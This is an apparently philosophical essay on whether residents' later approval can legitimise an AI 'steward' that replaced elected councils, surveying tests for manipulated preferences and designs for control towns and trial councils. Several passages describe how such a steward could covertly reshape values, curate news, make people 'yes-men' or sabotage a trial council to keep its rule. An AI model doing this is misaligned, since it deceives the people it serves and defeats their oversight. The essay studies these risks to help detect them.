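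A steward makes decisions for other people, and their later approval may not justify those decisions. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) retells a story about an old circus clown whose father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but few people would think it justified what he did.

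Howard also discusses a case from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist gives a patient a treatment that changes her philosophical beliefs. Rawls thinks that her later approval doesn't justify the treatment. If we ask the psychiatrist why she will approve, his only answer is that he will have treated her. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses her approval too quickly. All our values have causes, and the patient might develop reasons for her new outlook that she can defend independently. Parents who make their children take piano lessons also change what the children value, and we don't usually object.

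Howard thinks it is a mistake to consider only the attitude that one option would produce. The clown's father should also have asked how his son would feel with unbroken legs. The son would probably have been glad of them, and reasonably so. His gladness about his broken legs is harder to trust, because breaking them took away most of his other options and he may simply have adapted. The comparison therefore favours leaving his legs alone. Howard doesn't ask which version of the son would be more glad, because the father's choice changes the values the son would judge by.

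Sometimes the comparison doesn't settle which choice is better. In an example of Harman's that Howard takes up, parents must decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives partial hearing. Whichever they choose, the child may grow up to be glad of it, and with good reason. Harman thinks the implant is the better choice and Howard leaves this open, but they agree that the two choices aren't equally good just because the child would be glad of either. Howard concludes that the parents must keep deliberating on other grounds.

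If the town had kept its councils for those thirty years, perhaps 75 of 100 adults would now approve of them. The steward's 80 votes would then be like the gladness of the child with the implant, and would not show that closing the councils was right. If many of the 80 had merely adapted to losing the councils, the case would be closer to the clown's.

Howard also distinguishes endorsing a decision from accepting its results. If a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and happens to quadruple it, the child may be happy to have the money and still think the gamble was wrong. Likewise, a voter who keeps the cheap housing has not necessarily endorsed how the steward came to provide it.

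The comparison with parents fails in two ways for a town. First, Howard writes about parents partly to set aside the question of who has authority to decide, because a baby can't decide for itself. The town's adults could, and 65 of them had already formed a view. Second, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Howard quotes, describes parental control as a wager that the child will later see its wisdom. If the wager succeeds, the same person who disliked the lessons as a child comes to value them. But if the founders who wanted the councils die at the same rate as the rest, about 31 of the 65 will die before the vote, and their successors' approval can't count as their consent.

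### Lives that people can't imagine beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it changes what people care about and they can't know what it is like until they have had it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that such experiences undermine a common way of making big decisions, which is to imagine how each life would feel and pick the better one. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't do this if she can't imagine being a parent. Paul suggests that such a person could choose partly by asking whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

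Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that people can imagine pregnancy and parenthood. Even if they couldn't, a woman could rationally decide whether to have a child by relying on what other people tell her about the value of doing so. Harman also considers the objection that this testimony is unreliable because parents are glad their own children exist, which influences what they say.

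The town's founders could not imagine thirty years under a steward, and they had nobody to ask because no one had lived under one. The younger voters can't imagine governing through councils, but they can ask older neighbours or visit towns that still have councils. This gives the later society a partial advantage. It is only partial because the older neighbours have spent thirty years adjusting to the steward and may not be impartial about it.

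Paul's suggestion is also harder to defend when the choice is made for a town. A woman who has a child to find out what parenthood is like mostly bears the risk herself, but if founders install a steward partly to discover what their society would become, much of the risk falls on children who had no say.

### Weighing past, present and future values

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which is that someone whose values change over her life should choose by a weighted average of her past, present and future values. This could be applied to the townswoman with a habit weight of 4, who would otherwise value the councils at 10 and the allocation at 7. The vote affects what her future self will be used to.

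| Outcome | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the councils | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Keep the allocation | 7 | 11 | 11 |

With equal weights, restoring the councils scores about 12.7 and keeping the allocation about 9.7. If p, n and f are the weights on her past, present and future selves, adding up to 1, restoring the councils scores higher whenever 7p + 3f is greater than n. If she ignores the future, this happens when her past self has more than one-eighth of the weight. If she ignores the past, it happens when her future self has more than a quarter. She would keep the allocation only if she gave more than three-quarters of the weight to how she feels on polling day.

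Philosophers who think that people's reasons come from their desires disagree about whether future desires should count. According to Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, one camp treats only current desires as fundamental sources of reasons. Shemmer grants that our future reasons sometimes have authority over what we decide now.

Counting future desires also gives an advantage to whichever option most successfully changes what people want. Suppose the steward's next set of school lessons could raise the future self's score for the allocation from 11 to 21. With equal weights, keeping the allocation would then score 13 and beat the councils, although the allocation itself had not improved. Giving the past more weight reduces this advantage but ties people to values they may have outgrown. The method also requires a common scale, because otherwise different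 selves could outweigh each other by giving extreme scores, as the two Bobs could.

The averages for the whole town differ if we count how many people hold each opinion instead of how strongly they hold it. Let w be the weight on the earlier society's opinions. Support for the councils is then 65w + 20(1 − w) percent, or 20 + 45w, which exceeds 50 only if w is greater than two-thirds. So the councils have majority support only if the founders' opinions count for more than twice as much as the later society's.

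A woman can choose the weights for her own life, and she is the one who lives with the result. In the town, people who want the councils would choose a high w and people who want the allocation would choose a low one, so setting the weights reopens the dispute they were supposed to resolve. A high w would also give weight to the preferences of people who have died, at the expense of those who have to live with the outcome.

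### Idealised judges

Another answer is to ask what people would want if they could think better, rather than let either society decide as it stands. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would also consider how people's wishes would develop if they had grown up further together, and would act where these wishes agree. Under this approach, the town's 80 votes would matter only as evidence of what better-informed residents would want. Like Nussbaum's list, this approach sets a standard outside present wants, but it still draws that standard from the residents' own values.

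In a long reflection, actual people do the thinking. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), suggests that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needs to work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Conitzer also mentions a long period of reflection as one way people might find reasonably good answers to the philosophical problems that very powerful AI raises, if they can avoid a race to build it.

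Both ideas would correct mistakes either society could make. An idealised voter would know whether the old councils took bribes and whether a new council could run the buses on time. If the idealised founders and the idealised later residents agreed, it would no longer matter whose judgement counts. But a founder who loved arguing at meetings and a young man who finds them vulgar could both learn every relevant fact and still want different things. The procedure would then have to start from one of them or give each a weight.

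How people would develop may also depend on the order in which they learn things. Suppose a resident would end up supporting the councils if she spent a year at meetings and then read about their corruption, but would oppose them if she read about the corruption first. She learns the same facts either way, so "what she would want if she knew more" has no single answer. Whoever runs the procedure can choose the result by choosing the order, without lying. Predicting how a whole culture would develop over decades involves many such choices, and some of them would also require assumptions about how AI systems would behave during that time.

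Another of Conitzer's ant stories shows how those in charge can substitute their own judgement for that of the people they are interpreting. Humans set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences to work out what ants would want if they understood physics and space travel. The council decides that some ants should travel close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is a fact about what ants would want here, because ants that could understand the question would have to be very different creatures. If the council settled on maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, that would mostly reflect its own view of what is good for ants.

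The town's residents are much easier to interpret than ants, but a 25-year-old with thirty years' experience of council government would still be an older woman with a different life. Someone has to decide which of her present traits this older woman would keep, and the steward would probably be the best at predicting this. It would then be judging its own work through voters it had imagined. Even an honest steward might treat a preference for its allocation as wisdom and a wish for the councils as a prejudice that better-informed people would lose.

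A long reflection avoids relying on predictions, but somebody has to keep the peace while it goes on. Goertzel proposed his AI Nanny partly for this purpose. If the reflection lasted for generations under such a steward, the people who finished it would have grown up in the steward's schools and used its archives. They would be a later society too, and the founders could raise the same doubts about their conclusions.

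It is hard to say whether a biased procedure would matter less if there were objective moral truths. Conitzer notes that people who believe in such truths may be more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligent AI, since it would be more likely than they are to discover what is right. But he asks whether they would accept its answer if it found that humanity should gradually die out. If there are no such truths, there is nothing outside the procedure to check its results against.

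The residents would also lose some of the control that an ordinary vote gives them. They can check a vote by recounting the ballots, but if an extrapolation implies that wiser versions of them would have voted the other way, they can't easily tell whether the mistake is theirs or the extrapolation's.

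## Judging an endorsement by how it was formed

Whoever predicts what wiser residents would want has a lot of control over the answer. A more modest approach is to take the residents as they are and find out how each came to prefer the steward's allocation. Philosophers, as well as writers on political power and on AI, have proposed tests of whether a preference is really a person's own.

Four hypothetical voters illustrate the four histories that could have led to the town's vote. All of them sincerely want to keep the allocation. Ruth resented losing the councils, compared the two systems over many years, and changed her mind. Edith stopped wanting the councils after her petitions failed. Martin has heard mostly about corrupt councils, because the steward chose which stories reached the local news. Leo is 25, has little idea what councils did, and votes for the arrangement he knows.

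### Approval on reflection

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's ordinary desires from their desires about what to desire. An unwilling addict, for example, wants a drug and also wants to stop wanting it. Gerald Dworkin used this distinction to define autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. Colburn points out that on this view adaptation would be a defect only if the person would reject the adapted preference on reflection.

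An interviewer could apply this test by asking voters what they want and whether they are glad to want it. That would identify a man who votes for the allocation because politics bores him but wishes he cared more. Ruth, Edith, Martin and Leo would probably all pass. Edith is glad to be rid of a painful longing, Martin thinks any decent person would dislike corrupt councils, and Leo sees nothing to regret.

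The test can also favour the wrong desire, as in Marilyn Friedman's example of an obedient wife. The wife dislikes washing the dishes but wishes to have only obedient desires. Friedman thinks she may be more autonomous if she acts on the dislike and tries to change the wish. Similarly, Leo may feel briefly irritated when the steward moves his bus stop without asking anyone, and then ashamed because he learned at school that good citizens don't complain. The irritation could be a better guide to what he values than the shame.

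Defenders of Dworkin's view have amended it to handle such cases, but Colburn thinks they still need to explain why higher-order desires should have authority over other desires. A desire isn't more truly someone's own just because it is about another desire.

Dworkin knew that other people can tamper with someone's reflection, so he also required it to be independent, and gave hypnosis and subliminal influence as examples of what would undermine that independence. But he admitted he had no general account of how to distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. Such an account seems to require looking at how a preference arose.

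### Learning where a preference came from

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) judges whether a desire is a person's own by how it developed. Roughly, the desire is hers if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it, provided that nothing was impairing her reflection. An independent historian could apply this test to the vote by telling each voter how their preference came about and seeing whether they reject that process.

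Ruth would presumably keep her preference, since she already knows where it came from. Martin would probably be angry to learn how the steward had chosen his news, and would want to read the missing stories before voting again. Edith might be as embarrassed as the fox, or she might shrug and say that giving up was sensible at the time. Leo would learn that he prefers the allocation because he has never known anything else, but he could accept this cheerfully because he still wouldn't know what he was missing. So the test identifies Martin, may identify Edith and is likely to miss Leo.

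The test can also lead people to reject sound opinions. Suppose that on the day Martin learns about the news, he also learns that his belief that vaccines work came from the steward's schools. In his anger he might drop both that belief and the one he formed from the news, though only the second depended on a biased selection of evidence. And the test requires an accurate history of each voter's preferences, which in this town would come largely from the steward's own archives.

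### Explanations that have to stay hidden

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Deciding for oneself has two conditions. First, a person must be disposed to judge her pursuits valuable if she reflects on them, even if she never has. Second, her reflection must be independent, so her commitments must not be subject to covert influence, which works only while she is unaware of it.

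He illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience start wanting ice cream. Each thinks she wants it because ice cream is delicious. If someone tells her about the adverts, she may go on wanting it, but she can't keep explaining the desire in the same way. Either she finds independent reasons for having an ice cream, or she disowns the desire and experiences it as an unwanted craving.

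This suggests checking whether a steward's campaign would still work if the steward announced it. If the steward told Martin, "We have shown you only the corrupt councils so that you would vote for us," the campaign would probably stop working on him. But if it announced that it had planted the park in spring so that people would enjoy it before the vote, many would go on enjoying the park. The steward's influence on Martin's opinion of the councils is therefore covert, while the park's influence may not be.

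Edith's preference also fails Colburn's test, for the same reason as the fox's. She can't go on thinking that the councils were worthless if she realises that she thinks so only because they are out of reach. Ruth passes easily, and so does Leo. He could say that he is voting for the allocation because it is all he knows, and that would still be the true explanation after he had said it. Preferences formed by habit also pass, since people can know that they prefer something because they are used to it.

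Colburn claims only that covert influence is enough to undermine independence. He leaves open whether a preference is independent whenever such influence is absent, so he isn't committed to saying that Leo has decided for himself. In a footnote, he also allows for covert methods that a person has chosen. Someone who can't change her character by her own efforts might ask an expert in covert persuasion to do it for her. The founders could have asked the steward to end an old feud in the town by whatever means worked. That request might excuse the steward's covert influence on the founders, but Leo never made such a request.

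### Acceptance that the steward's power produced

The tests so far concern a person's relation to her own preference. The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, considers her relation to whoever rules her. In his view, politics exists to replace a situation in which some people terrorise others. A state that claims authority over people, and tells them it would be wrong to resist, therefore owes each of them a justification, and its power to coerce them can't be that justification. But rulers can drill people into accepting their rule. So Williams adds what he calls the critical theory principle, that acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

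Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the fault this principle identifies is a kind of circular reasoning. People trust the rulers' claim to authority because the rulers taught them to, and they have no independent way to check whether the rulers are reliable on this point.

An investigator could gather much of the evidence about what caused an endorsement without asking voters how they feel. Martin's case is clear because the steward used its control of the news to make him accept its rule. Edith's acceptance also came from the steward's power, because she gave up on the councils when it closed them and refused her petitions. This holds even though the steward had no view about how she should feel.

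Ruth's case is less clear. The steward's power produced the punctual buses that changed her mind. But she could check the buses against her watch and her memory of the councils, so she had grounds for her opinion that didn't depend on trusting the steward. Leo's case is harder still. The steward closed the councils and didn't teach him about them, and it is unclear whether such an omission counts as producing his acceptance. Williams thinks the principle is sound but concedes that it is hard to decide what "produced by" means.

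Aytac's main objection is that the principle also discredits acceptance by people nobody has dominated. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when the grouping is trivial, and that attachment to a group distorts beliefs. Suppose the steward forcibly keeps people from a poorer district out of the town. Residents become proud to belong to such an orderly place, and out of pride they accept the steward's account of why it should rule. The steward's power has produced their acceptance, but the steward used that power on the outsiders. Aytac concludes that these residents are biased rather than dominated, and wants to narrow the principle to cases of domination.

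Both versions of the principle are useful for judging the town's vote, because a vote can express free consent without being good evidence. The proud residents may have consented freely, because nobody coerced them into their opinion. But their votes would still be poor evidence that the steward ought to rule, because they would have felt much the same pride under a worse steward that kept the same people out.

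### Whether people could change course

None of these tests clearly identifies what is wrong in Leo's case, but one from Nora Ammann, a researcher on AI risk, does. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she calls a change in someone's values illegitimate if the person couldn't determine and correct its course, or if something significantly impeded their ability to do so. Leo never had the information he needed to question how his political values were developing, so the change was illegitimate. Martin's was too, because the steward decided what he saw. Ruth's was not, because she kept comparing and could have changed her mind back at any time. Edith's case is borderline, because she couldn't bring back the councils but nobody stopped her from meeting friends who still cared about them.

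Ammann's main example is a company whose system recommends things to watch or read. Such a system can learn what people already like and, if it has enough influence over them, can also change what they like to match its predictions. Hardt and colleagues call a firm's ability to change a population this way its performative power. Ammann expects this kind of influence to make people's values simpler and easier to predict.

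If Ammann is right, inspectors could watch for a steward whose forecasts of public opinion become more accurate as opinion becomes more uniform. A researcher replying to her doubts this sign is reliable, because an AI might do better by making people's wants change constantly, as long as each new want was easy to satisfy. People in a town where fashions changed every month could seem lively and independent without ever wanting anything inconvenient for the AI.

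Ammann's test has the advantage that inspectors can apply it during the mandate. They can check whether parents could change a syllabus, whether anyone did, and whether residents could easily find people who disagreed with the steward. The main difficulty is deciding when an impediment is significant. No child chooses her first school or first language, yet most people don't think this makes her values illegitimate.

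### Whether the steward's aims show up in the residents

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggests looking for signs that an AI worked to shape people's values. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, he imagines an AI that must satisfy human preferences but can also change them. Getting people to hold one particular set of values would take a lot of what he informally calls optimisation power, and a slightly different AI would aim for a different set. So if the values people end up with depend sensitively on the details of the AI's goals, the AI has probably manipulated those people.

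Suppose designers tell a steward to pursue quiet streets or lively ones, whichever the town agrees on. They run two versions of it in simulation. Version A gets 10 points for each unit of quiet and 1 for each unit of liveliness, and version B gets the reverse. If neither can influence the town's choice, the difference doesn't matter, because once the town has chosen quiet, both versions do best by providing as much of it as they can. But if they can influence the choice, A gains by making the town want quiet and B by making it want liveliness. If two simulated towns began alike and ended up with opposite tastes, that would be strong evidence of manipulation.

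By this test, Martin's opinion would look manipulated, because a steward that wanted the councils back would have chosen different stories for him. Ruth's opinion of the buses would look honest if she would have formed it whatever the steward hoped she would think. Edith's wants depend on the steward's goals if some stewards with other goals would have kept the councils, even though her steward never tried to change her.

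Armstrong found a flaw in his own proposal. An AI could turn people into what he calls yes-men, who agree to anything it suggests. AIs with many different goals would all find this useful, so people would end up the same whichever AI they had, and the measure would show nothing wrong. Leo is partway to being a yes-man, because if he knows of no alternatives, he will accept whatever the steward proposes under both version A and version B. The test also has to run in a simulation accurate enough to predict how thirty years would change a population, because a real town can have only one steward at a time.

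### Defending answers one never gave

Several of these tests rely on people's own accounts of what they want and why. Experiments on "choice blindness" suggest that such accounts can be unreliable. In these experiments, which began with choices between photographs of faces, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for a different one and see whether she notices. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* notes that many participants miss the swap, even when researchers take attention and engagement into account.

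In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried this with politics near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. They recruited 162 volunteers in Malmö and Lund. Participants marked how they meant to vote, then rated 12 statements on which the left and right coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise the petrol tax. For 113 of them, the experimenter filled in a second form that favoured the opposite side and stuck it over the original answers without their noticing. Another 47 kept their own answers, and the remaining two were dropped because the trick failed.

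On average, 6.8 of the 12 answers were now false, and they were off by about 36 points on a 100-point scale. The experimenter asked participants to explain some of them as if they were real. Participants corrected only 22 per cent of the false answers they had to explain, and 47 per cent of participants corrected none. Those who made corrections said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one person said they suspected tampering. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92 per cent accepted a total that conflicted with the side they had started on.

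Their voting intentions then moved 15.9 points on average towards the side the false answers favoured, compared with 1.7 points towards the side the real answers favoured in the control group. Ten per cent went from firmly supporting one coalition to firmly supporting the other, and 19 per cent went from supporting one to being undecided. Hall and colleagues report that 48 per cent were open to changing sides, whereas opinion polls had suggested 10 per cent. But the 48 per cent includes 12 per cent who were undecided before and after, so the trick changed the stated allegiance of only about a third.

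The participants were volunteers with an average age of 30, and the researchers measured the effect within a single session. Strandberg later published *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes* (2018), according to a profile on The Conversation. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) found similar reversals in moral opinions, using a paper survey that altered itself. Hall thinks such results threaten the foundations of survey psychology (*How To Change the Opinion On Opinion Change*).

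Being able to give reasons for a preference is weak evidence about where it came from. The Swedish participants defended positions, some of which were the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. So if Martin gives an interviewer a thoughtful defence of the allocation, that is weak evidence that he has made the preference his own. In the ice-cream case, too, people who learn about the hidden adverts may find it easy to think of independent reasons for wanting ice cream.

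About half of the participants whom the trick didn't influence said they had ignored the total because of their ideology or how they had voted before, so the results don't show that people have no stable values. In a town that had gone thirty years without parties or elections, fewer residents would have a political identity to rely on.

Telling people their own history could mislead them if the records are wrong. Participants accepted the false answers partly because these seemed to be a record of what they had just written. If the steward's archive falsely stated that Edith had complained about the councils in the first year, she might believe it and start explaining why she had.

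Approval on reflection and Christman's test both depend almost entirely on what people tell an interviewer, though for Christman's test people must first hear how their preferences were formed. Colburn's test depends less on what people say, because an experimenter could reveal an influence to some voters and see whether their preference changes. The tests of Williams, Ammann and Armstrong rely mainly on evidence about what the steward did.

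### Residents who approve after full disclosure

A very capable steward might create a voter like Clara. Its schools told her openly that everyone's values come from somewhere, that the steward had decided to raise children who would be content under its rule, and how it did so. She has read the planning documents, and they are accurate. She is intelligent and calm, and she says she would choose the same upbringing for her own children. Nobody has shown that an AI can do this to a population, but it doesn't seem impossible, because ordinary families do something similar. A woman whose parents raised her to value honesty can know exactly how they did it and be grateful.

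The table shows which voters' preferences each test would accept.

| Test | Ruth, who learned | Edith, who gave up | Martin, whom the steward steered | Leo, who never knew | Clara, who approves after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on reflection | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Christman | Accept | Unclear | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Colburn | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
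| Williams | Accept | Reject | Reject | Unclear | Reject |
| Ammann | Accept | Unclear | Reject | Reject | Unclear |
| Armstrong | Accept | Unclear | Reject | Accept | Reject, unless she would approve of anything |

Clara's case is a counterexample to approval on reflection, because her higher-order desires support her preference. It is a counterexample to Christman's test too, because she knows the history of her preference and doesn't mind it. His condition about impaired reflection doesn't exclude her case, since nothing is obviously wrong with her thinking. She also isn't under covert influence in Colburn's sense, because the explanation of her preference stays the same after she learns it.

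Disclosing everything before a vote is still worthwhile, because a less skilful manipulator would probably lose the vote. Suppose the town would still approve after disclosure with probability 90 per cent if the steward had been honest, and 30 per cent if it had manipulated people clumsily. An inspector who thought these two equally likely should be 75 per cent confident of honesty once the town approves (90 divided by 120). But if a skilful manipulator would also win approval 90 per cent of the time, the result can't help the inspector tell it apart from an honest steward. Disclosure is therefore least informative about the stewards most able to change people.

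Clara's mind may be no different in kind from that of the woman whose parents taught her honesty. If there is a relevant difference, it must lie in who shaped her, what they stood to gain, and what else she could have become. So Williams's principle still applies to Clara, since the steward's power produced her acceptance of its rule, and telling her this doesn't change how she came to accept it.

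A softer reading of the principle gives a less definite answer. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes Williams's test as the counterfactual question of whether people would still have accepted their rulers without being subject to force. Asking Clara can't settle this because she has never been free of the steward's power, so someone would have to compare her with people who have been.

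Ammann's test applies only in part. If Clara could not have questioned her upbringing as a child, the change was illegitimate, however she feels about it now. But the steward might have left her every means of questioning it, including libraries, debates and visits to towns with councils, and been skilled enough at education to predict that she would never use them. It is hard to say whether someone can change course when a designer has made sure they won't want to. Armstrong's measure would flag Clara if the steward had given her specific values that suited its goals, but not if it had just made her agreeable.

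### Whether Williams's principle condemns ordinary schools

If Clara's acceptance of the steward doesn't count because the steward's schools produced it, then nearly everyone's political opinions might seem not to count either. Democracies also make children go to school and teach them that democracy is a good form of government. Aytac notes that compulsory schooling ultimately rests on threats, such as the power to take children away from their parents. A principle that disqualified all political opinions formed in this way would leave hardly any.

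Williams accepts that teachers have power over pupils and that pupils can learn true things from them. A child forced to study arithmetic can later check the answers by counting, and her teachers would have no obvious reason to teach that 7 + 5 = 12 if it were false. Lessons about the ruler's right to rule are different, because the ruler would benefit from teaching them whether or not they were true. In a passage that Aytac quotes, Williams also limits the principle to people who accept a claim *solely* because somebody's power made them, so a pupil who later finds other grounds for the claim can keep believing it.

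Arithmetic and most other subjects are therefore safe, but civics lessons are not entirely so. If a citizen supports democracy only because her state's schools told her to, her support does little to justify the state. This seems right, but it isn't very worrying, because most citizens of a democracy have other evidence. They can read newspapers that attack the government, vote for a party that wants to change the schools, and compare their country with others. Clara may have some of these options too, and the more she has that the steward doesn't control, the weaker the case for discounting her vote.

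The principle should apply to the founders too, since many of those who wanted the councils had gone to schools that the councils ran. But the founders had also sat through tedious meetings, lost votes and read about the chairman's friends in a newspaper that the council couldn't close. They had plenty of chances to learn the case against the councils, and 35 of the town's 100 adults had come to agree with it.

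## Judging an endorsement by comparison, and what must be set up before the vote

Testing how a preference formed requires a long private history of each voter, and a voter like Clara can pass several of these tests anyway. Another approach is to ask how likely the town would have been to keep the steward's allocation if it had been bad.

Suppose that, before the vote, the allocation is as likely to serve people better than the councils as to serve them worse, by whatever standard the society has settled on. The town would keep a better allocation 90 per cent of the time and, because voters make mistakes, a worse one 30 per cent of the time. By the same calculation as for approval after full disclosure, a vote to keep the allocation raises the probability that it is better from 50 to 75 per cent (90 divided by 120). But if thirty years of habit, schooling and persuasion lead the town to keep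 a worse allocation 85 per cent of the time, the same vote raises the probability only to about 51 per cent.

| Chance that the town keeps a worse allocation | Probability that the allocation is better, after a vote to keep it | Probability that it is worse, after a vote to restore the councils |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 85% | 51% | 60% |

Even in the last row, a vote to restore the councils is still some evidence, because residents who reject an arrangement they grew up with and have heard praised for decades probably have a reason.

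A large majority is weaker evidence than one might expect, because habit and schooling push most voters the same way. If 100 voters made their mistakes independently, 80 votes on one side would be overwhelming evidence, but with these shared influences the eightieth vote adds very little to the first few.

Nobody could measure these percentages for a real town. The calculation is still useful because it shows what kind of evidence is missing, which is evidence that would come out differently for a good allocation and a bad one. Suppose the town tries out its old councils before the vote, and residents turn against them 80 per cent of the time if the allocation is better but only 40 per cent of the time if it is worse. If they turn against them, the odds in favour of the allocation double, and the 51 per cent becomes 68. (This assumes that whatever misleads people in the vote doesn't mislead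 them equally in the trial.)

### Asking whether the steward should decide more

The easiest comparison to run needs only a questionnaire. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) wanted to detect status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. They cite a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had and 5.7 per cent chose what the other group had, though it was cheaper. In the low-reliability group, 58.3 per cent chose what they already had and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable supply.

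Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad. We ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present level is better than any level near it. Few levels can be better than all those near them, so if she has no explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

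In the town, the quantity could be the share of public decisions that the steward makes. Suppose that share is now 60%. A resident may think that both 50% and 70% would be worse. She would then be claiming that thirty years of administrative convenience happened to produce the right share.

She may have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that a change can be too risky, or that the difficulty of making it can outweigh its benefits. The second reason could justify the United States in keeping its old units of measurement even if metric ones are better. They also consider whether evolution has already tuned a human trait to its best level. The equivalent argument in the town would be that the steward has spent thirty years adjusting its own role and keeping what worked. But Bostrom and Ord point out that evolution selects for reproduction, which can differ from what makes lives go well. The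 steward's adjustments may likewise have favoured quiet administration over anything the residents value.

An extended version, the double reversal test, takes these answers into account. Suppose residents influence the steward through a yearly questionnaire and think that either more or less influence would be bad. They imagine that a fault ruins the questionnaire for three years. To make up for it, the town elects five people who can veto road plans. Then the questionnaire works again. If residents would not want to dismiss the five, they have accepted more influence than they began with. This gives them a strong reason to think that electing the five would be a good idea even without the fault.

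Bostrom and Ord consider the objection that people might have got used to the first intervention, and doubt that this would matter much. It could matter more here, because the town is trying to discount the effect of getting used to things. However, residents who only imagine the three years have had no time to get used to anything.

The town would need to preserve very little for these tests, mainly a set of questions that people outside the steward's control wrote before the mandate. The steward could still spoil the tests by teaching everyone a ready explanation of why the present level is right. It could also take over every public decision, leaving no opposite direction to ask about.

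Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test needs modifying and is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less decisive about large changes, and restoring the councils outright is a large change. The test also can't correct false beliefs. Martin, who has heard mostly about corrupt councils, could explain in detail why elected people should have no more power, but his explanation would rest on what the steward chose to show him.

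### Bringing the councils back for a trial

Stockholm tried its congestion charge before voting on it. A town could likewise restore its old councils for a few years and then hold the vote. This would help Leo most, since he could go to a meeting and perhaps get a decision changed. It would also help people whose low opinion of the councils rests on a belief that a year of meetings could disprove.

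A short trial would be unfair to an inexperienced council. Suppose the allocation scores 7 every year, while a restored council scores 4 in its first year, 5 in its second, 6 in its third, 7 in its fourth and 8 from then on. The council would average only 5.5 over a four-year trial, although it is better in the long run. The town would lose 6 points in the first three years and gain 1 point a year from the fifth, so it would break even at the end of the tenth. A trial of two or three years could still be informative if residents looked at how quickly the council was improving as well as at its results.

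The founders could reduce these losses by keeping a small elected body with a real budget throughout the mandate. If residents had always elected the committee that ran the parks, some of them would have chaired a difficult meeting, though the parks might have been slightly worse for thirty years. The town would also need public accounts that a person can read, and a law that gives the trial council its full powers on the first day.

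People may be reluctant to commit to a council that could disappear. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, note that temporary laws, such as expiring tax credits for renewable energy, can deter the long-term investment a policy needs to have its full effect. An able administrator might similarly refuse to leave a secure job for a two-year post on a trial council. Guaranteeing her salary for longer would help, but it would make the trial more expensive.

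A steward that wanted the trial to fail could put off road repairs until the council had to pay for them. It could also stop helping abruptly, so that the buses ran late in the first week. An outside engineer should therefore inspect the roads before the handover, and the steward should have to give the council the same data and staff it used. Even after a fair trial, people would still be much more used to the allocation, because they would have lived with it for ten times as long.

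### Towns that kept their councils

Some towns could keep their councils for the whole mandate, to help estimate one baseline, the values people would have come to hold without the steward. The best way to choose these towns would be to draw lots among those willing to accept either arrangement. If the steward chose, it could pick the towns with the worst councils, and if towns chose for themselves, those that kept their councils would probably be the ones that liked them most.

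Before the vote, an independent pollster would ask people in both groups of towns which arrangement they wanted. In the steward's towns, 20 residents in 100 want the councils. If 20 in 100 people in the council towns want the allocation, the result resembles the Californian one and shows mainly that people like what they have. If 45 in 100 want it, the allocation attracts many people who haven't had a chance to get used to it, which would be better evidence for it than the 80 votes. The pollster could also compare results that don't depend on opinion, such as rents and how often residents got a decision changed.

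People moving between towns would complicate this. Those who like meetings would move to council towns and those who hate them would leave, so both groups would look more content with their own arrangement. Researchers could allow for some of this by grouping people by where they lived when the mandate began.

The comparison would need a fair number of council towns, because with only one, a flood or a bad chairman could decide the result. They would need the same money per head as the other towns, along with schools and news that the steward didn't supply. The steward could undermine them by hiring away their best administrators or giving them the worst train times. The comparison would also miss anything the steward did for everybody, such as keeping the peace, since council towns would benefit from that too.

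If a change turns out well, keeping a town out of it is hard to justify to the people who live there. Bostrom and Ord defend giving some people a benefit that others can't yet have. They ask whether it would have been better for nobody to have learned to read when only elites had access to education, and they clearly think not. This supports letting a steward begin with some towns, but not deliberately leaving out a town it could include.

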